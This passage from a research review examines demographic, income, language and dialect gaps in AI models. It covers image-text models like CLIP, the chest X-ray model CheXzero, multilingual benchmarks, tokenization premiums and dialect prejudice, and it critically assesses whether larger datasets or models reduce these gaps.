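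Rarity in captions clearly contributes to CLIP's lower accuracy on assistive devices. After adjusting for the number of search terms, Massiceti and colleagues found that captions mention these devices 16 to 17 times less often than common objects. They then gave CLIP's image encoder five example pictures of each object in place of its name. Accuracy on pictures of single objects rose to 86.2% for assistive devices and 88.3% for common objects, almost closing the gap. The encoder could therefore already tell most of these devices apart, and CLIP mainly lacked a link between their appearance and their names. In cluttered scenes, however, the examples still left a gap of 14.6 percentage points.

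Labels are a large part of the problem on Dollar Street. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to name the object in each photograph and found that, on average, 38% of the names did not match the original labels. A photograph of charcoal from a home in Malawi with an income of $84 a month is labelled "toothpaste", because people there used it to clean their teeth. The dataset also labels clay pots and cool boxes "refrigerator".

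The researchers replaced labels with descriptions of what the object does, such as "object that provides a place to sleep" for "bed". This reduced CLIP's accuracy gap between high-income and low-income homes by a median of 6 percentage points. Wording therefore accounts for some of the gap, but CLIP still did worse on low-income homes.

Gustafson and colleagues checked whether people in different regions use the labels differently. Annotators disputed the labels of 18% of the photographs they examined. When the researchers asked more people about these photographs, about half rejected the label, whether they came from the same region as the photograph (49%) or elsewhere (47%). The similar rates are evidence against regional differences in what the words mean, but they don't show that the labels are good, since people in every region could agree that a label fits badly.

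Annotators in the same study noted how each photograph differed from three typical ones of the same object, and the researchers checked which differences were most common among the models' mistakes. Unusual texture, a partly hidden object and dark lighting were most closely associated with the accuracy gap between income groups. Annotators marked texture as a difference in 10.2% of low-income photographs and 2.0% of high-income ones. Image resolution had almost no relationship with accuracy.

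This analysis is partly circular, because the "typical" photographs were those that an existing model had recognised most confidently. Pictures that look different from them are almost certain to be harder for similar models. Even so, a model trained to rely less on texture was 4.1 points more accurate on the low-income photographs marked for texture, which suggests that the analysis found a real weakness.

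More data from poor households would help with unfamiliar objects, and better labels would help with objects that have several names or uses. For dark or badly framed photographs, an app could guide users as they take the picture. A single accuracy figure for "low-income homes" or "blind users" does not show which remedy would help most.

### Chest X-rays

Performance gaps are most serious where a wrong answer can delay treatment. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a version of CLIP for reading chest X-rays. Its developers had trained CLIP further on X-rays and the accompanying reports from a Boston hospital, without separate disease labels. CheXzero diagnoses by comparing an X-ray with sentences such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia".

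The researchers used about 859,000 X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They focused on under-diagnosis, in which a model wrongly judges an ill person to be healthy. For a given disease, let $FN_A$ be the number of ill people in group $A$ that the model misses and $TP_A$ the number it catches. The difference in under-diagnosis between two groups is

$$\Delta=\frac{FN_A}{FN_A+TP_A}-\frac{FN_B}{FN_B+TP_B}$$

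If the model misses fluid around the lungs in 30 of 100 Black women who have it and 20 of 100 White men who have it, the miss rates differ by 10 percentage points.

On the Boston data, CheXzero under-diagnosed women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 more than others, and Black women more than either women or Black people overall. The under-diagnosis rate differed by about 20 points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. In the Spanish data, which did not record race, the rate differed between women and men by more than 5 points for 31 of 48 findings, and between age groups by more than 20 points for 45 of them.

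The model wrongly classified some groups as healthy more often than others, and it wrongly classified those same groups as ill less often. This suggests that the problem is partly the model's cut-off between healthy and ill, and not only how well it distinguishes them. Using a different cut-off for each group might reduce under-diagnosis, but it would also produce more false alarms, and hospitals would have to decide whether a patient's race should affect the result.

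Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from Stanford. For the three conditions they highlight, CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but its results differed more by sex, age and race than theirs did.

The comparison by race is less certain than the paper suggests. About 5% of the X-rays in the full Stanford dataset are from Black patients. If the test set has a similar share, it contains only about 36 X-rays from Black patients, and fewer that show any particular condition. The published P values, as low as $10^{-206}$, probably come from comparing repeated resamples of the same X-rays, so they greatly overstate the certainty. The study's results on the much larger Boston dataset are better evidence that the model is biased, but the radiologists did not diagnose those cases.

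The cause is also unclear. A simple classifier could use CheXzero's embeddings to identify Black patients fairly well, while radiologists who saw the same X-rays did barely better than chance at identifying race. The model may use race as a shortcut, but its diagnoses do not necessarily depend on the racial information in its embeddings. Training on disease labels does not reliably reduce the gaps. A conventional model trained this way, with similar accuracy, had larger gaps than CheXzero on Boston test data but generally smaller ones on data from other hospitals.

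There is little direct evidence on whether newer models have narrowed these gaps. According to *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, an August 2026 review, earlier research on unfairness in medical AI does not directly address models that combine images and text. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) tested the general chat models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published radiology cases, changing only the patient's stated race and sex. Some tests used the images, and others used written descriptions of them.

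Horiuchi and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in accuracy in 10 of 216 comparisons between racial groups and 4 of 72 between the sexes, and concluded that the models were biased. But they did not correct for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of 5%, chance alone would produce about 11 significant results among 216 comparisons and about 4 among 72. Their results are therefore what one might see from models unaffected by a stated race or sex.

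This is mildly reassuring, but it does not settle the concern from the CheXzero results that a model may read real X-rays of Black women less accurately. The test changed the description of the patient and kept the images the same, so it could not detect that problem. The models were also often wrong for everyone. With images, GPT-5 found the right diagnosis about half the time, and the other two models did so about a quarter of the time.

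### What benchmarks leave out of daily use

Benchmarks count every photograph equally, whether the object is a toothbrush or a bottle of pills. They also allow only one attempt, while a person using an app can take another picture, ask another question or get help. A 15-point accuracy gap could therefore cause little trouble or a serious accident, depending on what people photograph and whether they notice the mistakes.

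Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, studied 20 blind and low-vision people who used an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks. The app described each photograph, and users could then ask questions about it. Of the 551 descriptions collected, 91.8% contained no invented details. In the researchers' earlier study of an app with an older captioning model, only 32% of descriptions got the top score for accuracy. That score was a stricter test than having no invented details, because the description had to match what a person would say, but the difference is so large that descriptions have very likely improved.

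Answers to follow-up questions were much less reliable. About 22% were incorrect, and the app declined to answer another 11% of the questions. Among answers about text and graphics, 35% contained an error, including wrong addresses, cooking times and doses of medicine. Users could not easily check these details, and they still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.8 out of 5 on average. Low ratings typically came when users could check an answer immediately. When one person asked whether a cheese had blue mould, the app said it did not, but a friend nearby could see the mould.

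All the participants were experienced users of such apps, and GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, so beginners or people with newer apps may get different results. The study describes well what blind users get from one model, but because it had no sighted group using the same app, it cannot show whether the gap Massiceti and colleagues found between blind users' photographs and other people's has narrowed.

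## Language models: unequal performance across languages and dialects

Text-only models, the original target of "Stochastic Parrots", also work better for some people than for others, depending largely on the language and, within English, the dialect they write in.

Languages have very unequal shares of web text. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) puts English at 41% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and Fijian at 0.0001%. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that, excluding English, Russian accounted for 13.3% of the documents in the web dataset FineWeb2 and all African languages together for less than 0.5%. Researchers call a language low-resource if little digital text exists in it, even if it has many speakers. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers, but much of the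 Philippine internet is in English.

### The gap with English

One common test, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as law and medicine. Global-MMLU extends it to 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each current model's score in each language as a percentage of that model's English score. An earlier version gives figures for older models on a different set of translations. The Haiku models are the small, cheap ones.

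| Language | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 4 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 92.5% | 97.4% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Hindi | 80.1% | 96.6% | 96.7% | 99.4% |
| Swahili | 64.7% | 94.0% | 89.5% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 46.1% | 87.0% | 78.9% | 98.5% |

Haiku 3.5 answered at most 46% of the Yoruba questions correctly, where guessing among four options would get 25%. For the strongest current model, the gap between English and Yoruba has nearly closed. Part of this improvement is a ceiling effect, because a model that already answers almost every English question correctly has little room to improve in English. The cheap model still does clearly worse in Yoruba than in English, so people who cannot afford the best model lose more by not writing in English.

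Other evidence also suggests that the best models do well on this kind of test. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% across the 42 languages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 93.2% on a shorter version that includes Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese, according to Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*.

Azime and colleagues compared slightly older models on seven tasks in English and 14 African languages. GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's open model, averaged 80.6 in English but only 43.5 in the African languages. A model's English score is therefore a poor guide to its performance in African languages. Some individual results look unreliable, however. Llama 4 scored 11% in English on the multiple-choice knowledge questions, well below chance, which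 suggests a problem with the format of its answers.

In a harder test, Burkert and colleagues at the translation company RWS had 53 models translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and then back into English. Three AI judges scored how much of the meaning survived. On the harder half of the sentences, German averaged 0.88 out of 1 and Fijian 0.29. The Fijian figure is about 2.2 on the judges' original five-point scale, where 2 means a substantial part of the meaning is missing or wrong. On a sample of 300 translations, the judges' average scores agreed with those of three professional linguists about as well as the linguists agreed with one another.

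The scores correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl. Maltese was an exception, scoring around 0.74 despite having very little web text. Burkert and colleagues suggest that careful translations and institutional support helped, since Maltese is an official language of the European Union.

Between the oldest and newest models in the study, the average for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for high-resource languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reached about 0.74 on low-resource languages.

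Speakers of small languages have therefore gained a lot from recent large models, which is evidence against a simple version of the 2021 complaint. They can also benefit indirectly. In *From LLM to NMT* (2024), researchers used Claude to generate Yoruba-English training data for much smaller translation models, which matched or beat Google Translate and a 54-billion-parameter model from Meta.

### What translated tests miss

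The gap in Yoruba is 1.5% on Global-MMLU, but the losses in translation are much larger, most likely because the tests measure different abilities. Someone who reads a language fairly well can pass a multiple-choice exam in it without being able to write it well.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) examined two other multilingual tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. Six open models ranked almost the same on the multilingual mathematics test as on an English one, with a correlation of 0.94. The models also did most of their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question. A better score on such a test may therefore only mean that a model has become better at mathematics. Anthropic's table largely avoids this problem by dividing each score by the model's English score, but it still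 doesn't measure writing.

Skorobogat and colleagues recommend round-trip translation, the method that Burkert and colleagues also used. Its scores matched users' ratings of the six models almost perfectly. But those ratings covered only seven major languages, including French and Chinese, so they can't confirm that the method works for Fijian. The method also requires the model to translate into Fijian and back, so a low score could mean that the model writes bad Fijian or that it misreads good Fijian.

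Translated questions also carry over the concerns of the people who wrote them. For example, an exam question about American law is still about American law after it is translated into Swahili. For *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 350 researchers in over 65 countries instead wrote questions about everyday life by hand, in 141 language varieties. Each variety has only 100 questions, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points, and the test can detect only large gaps in performance.

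Some languages are missing for other reasons. Burkert and colleagues left out Kurdish because they wanted languages with one settled written standard, and Kurdish has two competing standards and two writing systems.

### Judging people by their dialect

A language model can understand a dialect and still associate its speakers with negative traits. Linguists have long tested people for this kind of bias with the matched-guise method, in which listeners judge the character of speakers from recordings in two languages or dialects. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the method for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024).

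They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translations of them into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and recorded how probable the model found various adjectives as the next word. They never mentioned race. If $a_i$ is the prompt with the $i$-th tweet in African American English, and $s_i$ is the same prompt with the standard version, the association of an adjective $x$ with the dialect is

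$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid a_i)}{P(x\mid s_i)}$$

Suppose the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after one version and 0.2% after the other. That pair contributes $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference on average. The researchers also used unpaired tweets, which are more realistic but differ in content as well as dialect, and got broadly similar results.

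Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other older models associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", but the adjectives they associated with the dialect were all negative.

According to Hofmann and colleagues, these hidden stereotypes were worse than any recorded in experiments on people since 1933. The comparison is not quite fair, because the human studies asked about a named group rather than a dialect, and people may also be harsher when they judge speech. In one experiment the researchers cite, listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when he used African American English.

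The models also made less favorable decisions about speakers of the dialect. They linked these speakers less with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and more with cook, guard and singer. In imaginary trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. For defendants described in the prompt as guilty of murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures show that the prejudice affects choices as well as adjectives, but they are not estimates of real harm, because no court decides cases this way. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text suggested that the models were not simply reacting to unusual spelling or grammar.

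Larger models processed African American English better and showed less prejudice when the prompt named African Americans, but they showed more prejudice against the dialect. The evidence that size itself increased this prejudice is weak, because the size classes mix model families with different training data, and the reported numbers of observations imply that the largest class contained only one model. A safer conclusion is that greater size did not solve the problem.

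Training on human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to adjust the model, did not solve the problem either. GPT-3.5, which had this training, had much more favourable open stereotypes than its predecessor GPT-3. Its hidden stereotypes were slightly stronger, but the difference could be due to chance.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Developers often use human ratings to train a reward model, which then scores the language model's answers. Mire and colleagues found that reward models matched people's preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American English, and often scored those texts below equivalent ones in standard English. Training on these scores could reward a language model for treating the dialect as inferior.

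### Dialect in newer models

The models in the 2024 study are now old. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) repeated the probing on ten open models, using 260 tweets of the same kind. They added versions in Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, and asked the models to describe the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate.

On average, negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after African American English than after standard American English, and positive ones about 11% less probable. When the models described the speaker as a neighbour, the word "shady" was 74% more probable. But the average effects were small compared with the variation between sentences, adjectives and models, and only modestly larger than the effects of changing trivial details, such as whether a person likes red or blue. The result supports the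 2024 finding mainly because the effect was in the same direction in nearly all the models.

The evidence for Nigerian Pidgin is weaker. Negative adjectives became more probable, but so did positive ones, and "loud" and "quiet" rose by almost the same amount. This looks more like general uncertainty than bias against Pidgin speakers, except that "foreign" was more than twice as probable for a Pidgin-speaking neighbour. Another weakness is that an AI model wrote the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them.

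Two other studies suggest that the effect depends on the model and the situation. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six models continue a text. Microsoft's Phi-4 chose a standard English continuation 59.9% of the time even after text in African American English, while Google's Gemma 3 chose the matching dialect 63.4% of the time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweet authors separately or in pairs, and found more bias when the models saw both versions together. This is worrying for hiring, which usually involves comparing applicants.

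This kind of probing is hard on the strongest commercial models because it requires the probabilities of particular words. Hofmann and colleagues had to modify their method for GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface restricted access to those probabilities. The newer results are therefore good evidence of a continuing problem in open models, but they do not show how the leading chatbots treat a job applicant who writes in African American English.

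### Why some languages cost more

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens. Common English words are usually one token each. The tokenizer's vocabulary comes from sample text, so words in a language that was rare in the sample get cut into many pieces, sometimes single bytes. Companies charge by the token, and a model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, is also a number of tokens. If $T(x)$ is the number of tokens in a text, researchers define the token premium of a language as

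$$P=\frac{\sum_i T(x_i^{\text{translation}})}{\sum_i T(x_i^{\text{English}})}$$

In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) counted tokens in 1,997 sentences of English news and in professional translations of them. With Tekken, the tokenizer of the French company Mistral, the English text took 53,975 tokens and the French took 70,724, or 1.31 times as many. The translation into Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, took about 773,000 tokens, 14.32 times as many as the English.

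At $2 per million tokens, processing the English text would cost 11 cents, the French 14 cents and the Khmer $1.55. A 128,000-token context window would hold about 7% as much Khmer as English. Replies in Khmer would also take longer, because models usually generate one token at a time.

Other tokenizers do much better on the same text:

| Language | OpenAI | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek | Gemma 3 | Mistral |
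|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

The worst premiums were once higher. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a premium of 19 for Shan, a language of Myanmar, with the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3. But improvement depends on the developer, and worse tokenizers are still in use. Dhivehi, the Maldivian language in the "Stochastic Parrots" example, still takes at least ten times as many tokens as English with the least suitable tokenizers that Serval tested.

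The tokenization premium can be higher with open models. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports a premium of 1.56 for Bengali with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but about 4.5 with those of two open models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. A school in Dhaka that runs an open model to avoid fees would need more memory and fit less text into the context window. Script is only part of the problem, since Yoruba had GPT-4o's highest premium in the same study although it uses the Latin alphabet.

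The French news text has about 18% more characters than the English original, so part of its premium comes from longer text. Premiums can't be used to compare prices between companies. For example, Anthropic's current tokenizer has a French premium of 1.45, within the usual range, but splits the English text into about 84,000 tokens, far more than its competitors' tokenizers do.

A low token count can also result from lost content. *Inherited Weights* (2026) explains that some tokenizers replace whole stretches of an unfamiliar script with a single "unknown" token. This may be why *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* found that an older multilingual BERT tokenizer handled Shan twice as efficiently as English.

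Developers could reduce the premium fairly easily when they build a new tokenizer. Serval trained small tokenizers on mixtures of English and French. Raising the French share from 0% to 25% cut the premium from about 1.8 to 1.17, but raising it further helped French little and made English worse. The trade-offs are harder for a tokenizer that has to divide its vocabulary among a hundred languages. Replacing the tokenizer of a finished model is also harder, because the model has to learn what the new tokens mean.

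### Data from the people who speak the language

Scraping more of the web does little for languages that have little text online. *Masakhane* (2020) introduced an alternative, a network of researchers formed in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning conference, to work on translation for African languages. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) reports that existing texts were often in closed journals or on paper, and that only five of the 2,695 affiliations at the field's five main conferences in 2018 were African institutions.

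In Masakhane's projects, speakers of a language help to choose the texts, label them and judge the results. They catch mistakes that a crawler would copy. When the network built a dataset for recognising the names of people and places in news, native speakers warned that the BBC's Yoruba pages used non-standard spelling and that its Kinyarwanda pages mixed dialects, according to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025). The dataset began with ten languages and grew to 21.

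*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) reports that Masakhane is collecting speech in 50 languages, aiming for 500 hours in each. That would be a major resource for those languages, though Africa has more than 2,000. Such collections are also tiny compared with the text used to pretrain a large model. They are most useful for adapting existing models and testing whether they work, so they complement large-scale training more than they replace it.

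*Power to the People?* (2022), a critical study of participatory AI, warns that organisations with enough computing power to exploit the data may benefit most, rather than the people who supplied it. Google's philanthropic arm and Microsoft's AI for Good Lab are among the supporters of Masakhane's recent work. Their money and computing resources help, but contributors are not guaranteed a say in how companies use the data or what they charge for the resulting models.

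## Whether larger models and datasets reduce or worsen the harms

"Stochastic Parrots" predicted that larger datasets would not by themselves bring in more diverse viewpoints. Since 2021, researchers have tested this prediction, mostly by comparing image-language models. Ideally, they would train the same model several times and change only the number of parameters or the amount of data. That is expensive, so most researchers compare published models, which usually differ in several ways at once.

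### From 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs

The open-source project OpenCLIP has published some CLIP designs in two versions, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on LAION-2B, a set of about 2.3 billion English image-caption pairs. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) first sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B, and ran a classifier that scores text as hateful, aggressive or targeted at someone. At least one score passed 50% for 0.298% of the sampled captions from LAION-400M and 0.344% of those from LAION-2B.

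The paper's headline figure is a rise of about 12%. This is deliberately cautious because it compares the top of the smaller dataset's margin of error with the bottom of the larger dataset's. The best estimates differ by 15%, or about five more captions in every 10,000. The total number of such captions would rise from about 1.2 million to 8 million, mostly because the larger dataset is nearly six times the size of the smaller one.

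The classifier is crude. For example, it gave an aggression score of 52% to a caption asking readers to tell a man to burn his pants. Such mistakes affect both datasets, so they distort the comparison less than the totals. A bigger problem for the comparison is that LAION also loosened its filter for the larger dataset, lowering the required similarity between image and caption from 0.30 to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of the increase, and it could explain all of it. In that case, the larger dataset was slightly worse because of how LAION built it, not because of its size.

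They then tested a large CLIP design with 428 million parameters on the Chicago Face Database. The database contains standardised portraits of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts who stated their own race and gender. The candidate labels were the four non-human and three crime-related ones from OpenAI's test, plus "human being".

| Top label | Trained on LAION-400M | Trained on LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
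| "Human being", all portraits | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| "Criminal", Black women | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| "Criminal", Black men | 14.0% | 77.4% |

The database has 197 Black people, about half of them men, so the last row represents a rise from roughly 13 men to 72. Accuracy on ImageNet improved from 73.9% to 75.4%, so a developer who looked only at that score would have preferred the second model.

Both models gave an insulting label to more than 80% of the people overall. The rates are this high because "human being" was the only harmless label, and people rarely write it in the caption of a portrait. The important comparison between the models is therefore which insulting label became more common and which labels it replaced.

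Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* that in this design "human being" became less probable for White men and for Black, White and Latina women. Black men are not among these groups, and the increase in "criminal" for them probably came mainly from probability shifting away from "suspicious person", the other common label. This shift from one insulting label to another is still disturbing.

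The 2024 study extended the test to 14 models and found that the effect of a larger dataset depended on the model design. In the large design, training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M raised the rate of "criminal" labels by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. In the smaller designs, which have about 150 million parameters, the same change lowered the rate by 20 points for Black men and 47 for Latino men. One small model trained on LAION-400M had labelled nearly every Black man a criminal, so its rate had a lot of room to fall. Rates for the ape and other animal labels were close to zero throughout.

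The fourteen models provide less evidence than their number suggests, because several are the same model saved one pass through the data earlier, and only three designs were available with both datasets. The names of the published versions also indicate that the LAION-2B models trained for longer, on about 32 to 34 billion examples counting repeats, compared with about 13 billion for the others. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that batch size and training time probably affected the results, and that someone could easily reverse them by choosing other labels or models. They argue that a harmful effect of scale was still hard to avoid with ordinary choices, but the results from their own smaller models are evidence against this.

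Al Sahili and colleagues compared two of the same designs using FairFace portraits and PATA, a collection of 4,934 pictures of people in settings such as offices and laboratories. They measured max skew, the relative difference between groups in how often they get a label. For crime labels, the results before and after the move from 400 million to 2 billion pairs were:

| Design and pictures | Gender skew | Race skew | People given a crime label |
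|---|---|---|---|
| Small, FairFace | 0.45 → 1.07 | 1.64 → 1.30 | 6% → 5% |
| Small, PATA | 1.86 → 1.98 | 0.69 → 1.34 | 8% → 7% |
| Large, FairFace | 2.18 → 2.65 | 2.76 → 4.02 | 3% → 3% |
| Large, PATA | 3.10 → 1.24 | 2.18 → 4.64 | 8% → 7% |

The paper's detailed results do not support the claim in its discussion that every measure of bias got worse with more LAION data. Including the tests with other stereotyped words, 14 of the 24 skews rose and 10 fell, which is close to what chance would produce. The clearest pattern is that the large design's racial skew rose on both sets of pictures. But the rise on FairFace is uncertain, because only 3% of people got a crime label, and a few portraits in the least affected group can change the ratio a lot.

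The large LAION-2B model appears to be the same one that labelled 77% of Black men as criminals in the test by Birhane and colleagues. Here it gave only 3% of people in FairFace a crime label. The main difference between the two tests is the list of candidate labels, which affects the results far more than any change in the training data.

The two teams tested the same published models, so neither independently replicated the other's result. Their agreement suggests that the greater racial bias of the large LAION-2B model is real and does not come from one set of portraits. Neither team could show that a second model trained in the same way would have the same bias.

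### One hundred billion pairs

The cleanest test of the effect of data size is *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. The researchers collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, ten times as many as in the largest previously reported dataset. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality or language. They drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs, and trained SigLIP models of three sizes on each of the three datasets.

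Every model processed 100 billion examples, which kept computation equal. Training therefore went through the smallest dataset a hundred times and the largest once. Random sampling kept each group's share of the data the same across datasets, so the experiment tests whether more examples help when the share stays small.

These are the results for the middle-sized model:

| Measure | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
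|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right Bengali caption | 9.2% | 33.6% | 36.3% |
| Finding the right German caption | 69.4% | 75.7% | 76.0% |
| Locating Dollar Street photographs | 36.4% | 35.9% | 41.7% |
| Naming Dollar Street objects | 49.8% | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 68.8% | 70.3% | 71.5% |
| Random images matched to "male" | 88.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| Gap between richest and poorest homes, in points | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
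| Largest gap between regions on GeoDE, in points | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Bengali makes up 0.113% of the full dataset. That share comes to about 1 million pairs in the smallest version, 11 million in the middle one and 113 million in the largest. The model trained on the smallest version could hardly use Bengali, while the others did far better with the same share. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs raised scores by another 2.6 points in Bengali and 0.3 in German. Across all the languages tested, rarer ones gained more from this increase, and the difference was wider for larger models.

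The Dollar Street result that Wang and colleagues emphasise measures how well the model could identify the country where a photograph of a home or household object was taken, given ten examples from each country. Its accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, which shows that its embeddings contained more information about how homes differ around the world. The largest model also improved, from 40.9% to 46.3%.

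However, knowing where a photograph was taken is of limited use to the person who took it, and might help someone stereotype them. Naming the object is closer to what a user would want. On that task, the middle-sized model got slightly worse at the last step, while the largest improved by about one point.

Gender associations barely changed. The researchers tested whether random ImageNet images, most of which show objects or animals, were more similar to "male" or "female". All nine models rated 83% to 88% of the images as closer to "male", and data size had no consistent effect. The test is odd because objects have no gender, but it does show which gender the models treat as the default. In a more natural test, the largest model matched FairFace portraits to one of two occupations, such as "nurse" or "doctor", and "secretary" or "manager". The differences between its results for women and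 men did not shrink when the data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs.

Wang and colleagues conclude that scale reduced performance gaps. This is reasonable for gaps between regions, since all three models had a smaller gap on GeoDE with 100 billion pairs than with 10 billion. But the smallest model's gap narrowed from 5.5 to 4.4 points partly because its accuracy for Europe fell from 94.0% to 93.3%, which does not improve its accuracy for Africa.

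The conclusion does not hold for income. The largest model correctly named 33.9% of objects from the poorest homes after training on 10 billion image-text pairs and 34.1% after training on 100 billion. Its accuracy gap between income groups was about 32 percentage points with both the smallest and largest datasets.

Users of chatbots may also not notice the gains. The researchers connected their encoders to PaliGemma, a small model that answers questions about images, and found no consistent improvement with more data. On multilingual tasks, PaliGemma scored 67.0 with an encoder trained on 1 billion pairs and 66.9 with one trained on 100 billion. The researchers trained PaliGemma only briefly in this experiment, so longer training might help it make better use of the encoder.

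Each model seems to have been trained only once on each dataset, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. The gains in rare languages and the flat gender results are more convincing because they recur across model sizes. Outsiders cannot check who appears in the data, because Google has not released it.

### More parameters

Larger models can store more detail, so they might handle unusual cases better, but they might also get better at exploiting misleading clues. Sarridis and colleagues compared these possibilities across their 194 models, using worst-group accuracy on the blond-hair test and the car test. In the car test, the model has to classify a car as an urban or country type, though the background and a nearby object may both point to the wrong answer, as when a pickup truck is on a city street next to a traffic light.

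This table gives the rank correlation of each factor with performance:

| Factor | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, hair | Worst group, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models did better in the hair test, the one that involves people, but they often had better training data too. Across 26 steps up in size within the same model family, with the same data and image settings, average ImageNet accuracy rose by 2.6 points, while worst-group accuracy fell by 0.6 points for hair and 4.2 for cars. The fall for cars is an average of very large changes in both directions. In one series of SigLIP 2 models, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% and back up to 50.4% as the models grew.

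The car test also suggests why size does not reliably help. The correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.52 when both clues agreed with the right answer, but 0.16 when both were misleading. Larger models seem to get better at using context, which helps only when the context points to the right answer. A larger model might similarly rely more on a kitchen or a uniform when it guesses who is in a picture, but a test with cars cannot establish that.

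The advantage of more data also needs a caveat, because including models that barely work makes data size look important. Some of the 194 models were trained on only 13 million pairs, and models trained on the smallest web collection averaged 3.8% on ImageNet. Models trained on LAION-2B did not clearly outperform those trained on the smaller LAION-400M. Their average worst-group accuracy was lower on hair (76.0% against 79.0%) and higher on cars (62.2% against 60.3%).

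For derogatory labels, the effect of model size depends on the group. Al Sahili and colleagues compared small and large CLIP models trained on the same data, and in five of six comparisons the larger model had a greater racial skew for crime labels. On FairFace, the racial skew of OpenAI's models rose from 1.81 in the small model to 5.28 in the large one, although the paper's text describes it as roughly unchanged. The gender skew of OpenAI's models on FairFace fell from 1.19 to 0.23 with size, but gender skew rose in three of the four comparisons of LAION models.

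Ghate and colleagues found that neither the number of parameters nor dataset size had a significant effect on how strongly their 131 models associated groups with pleasant or unpleasant words. Their analysis controlled for each model's dataset family, and most families come in only a few sizes, so it could easily miss a moderate effect of dataset size. The result is better evidence that adding parameters does not cause a large, general increase or decrease in these associations.

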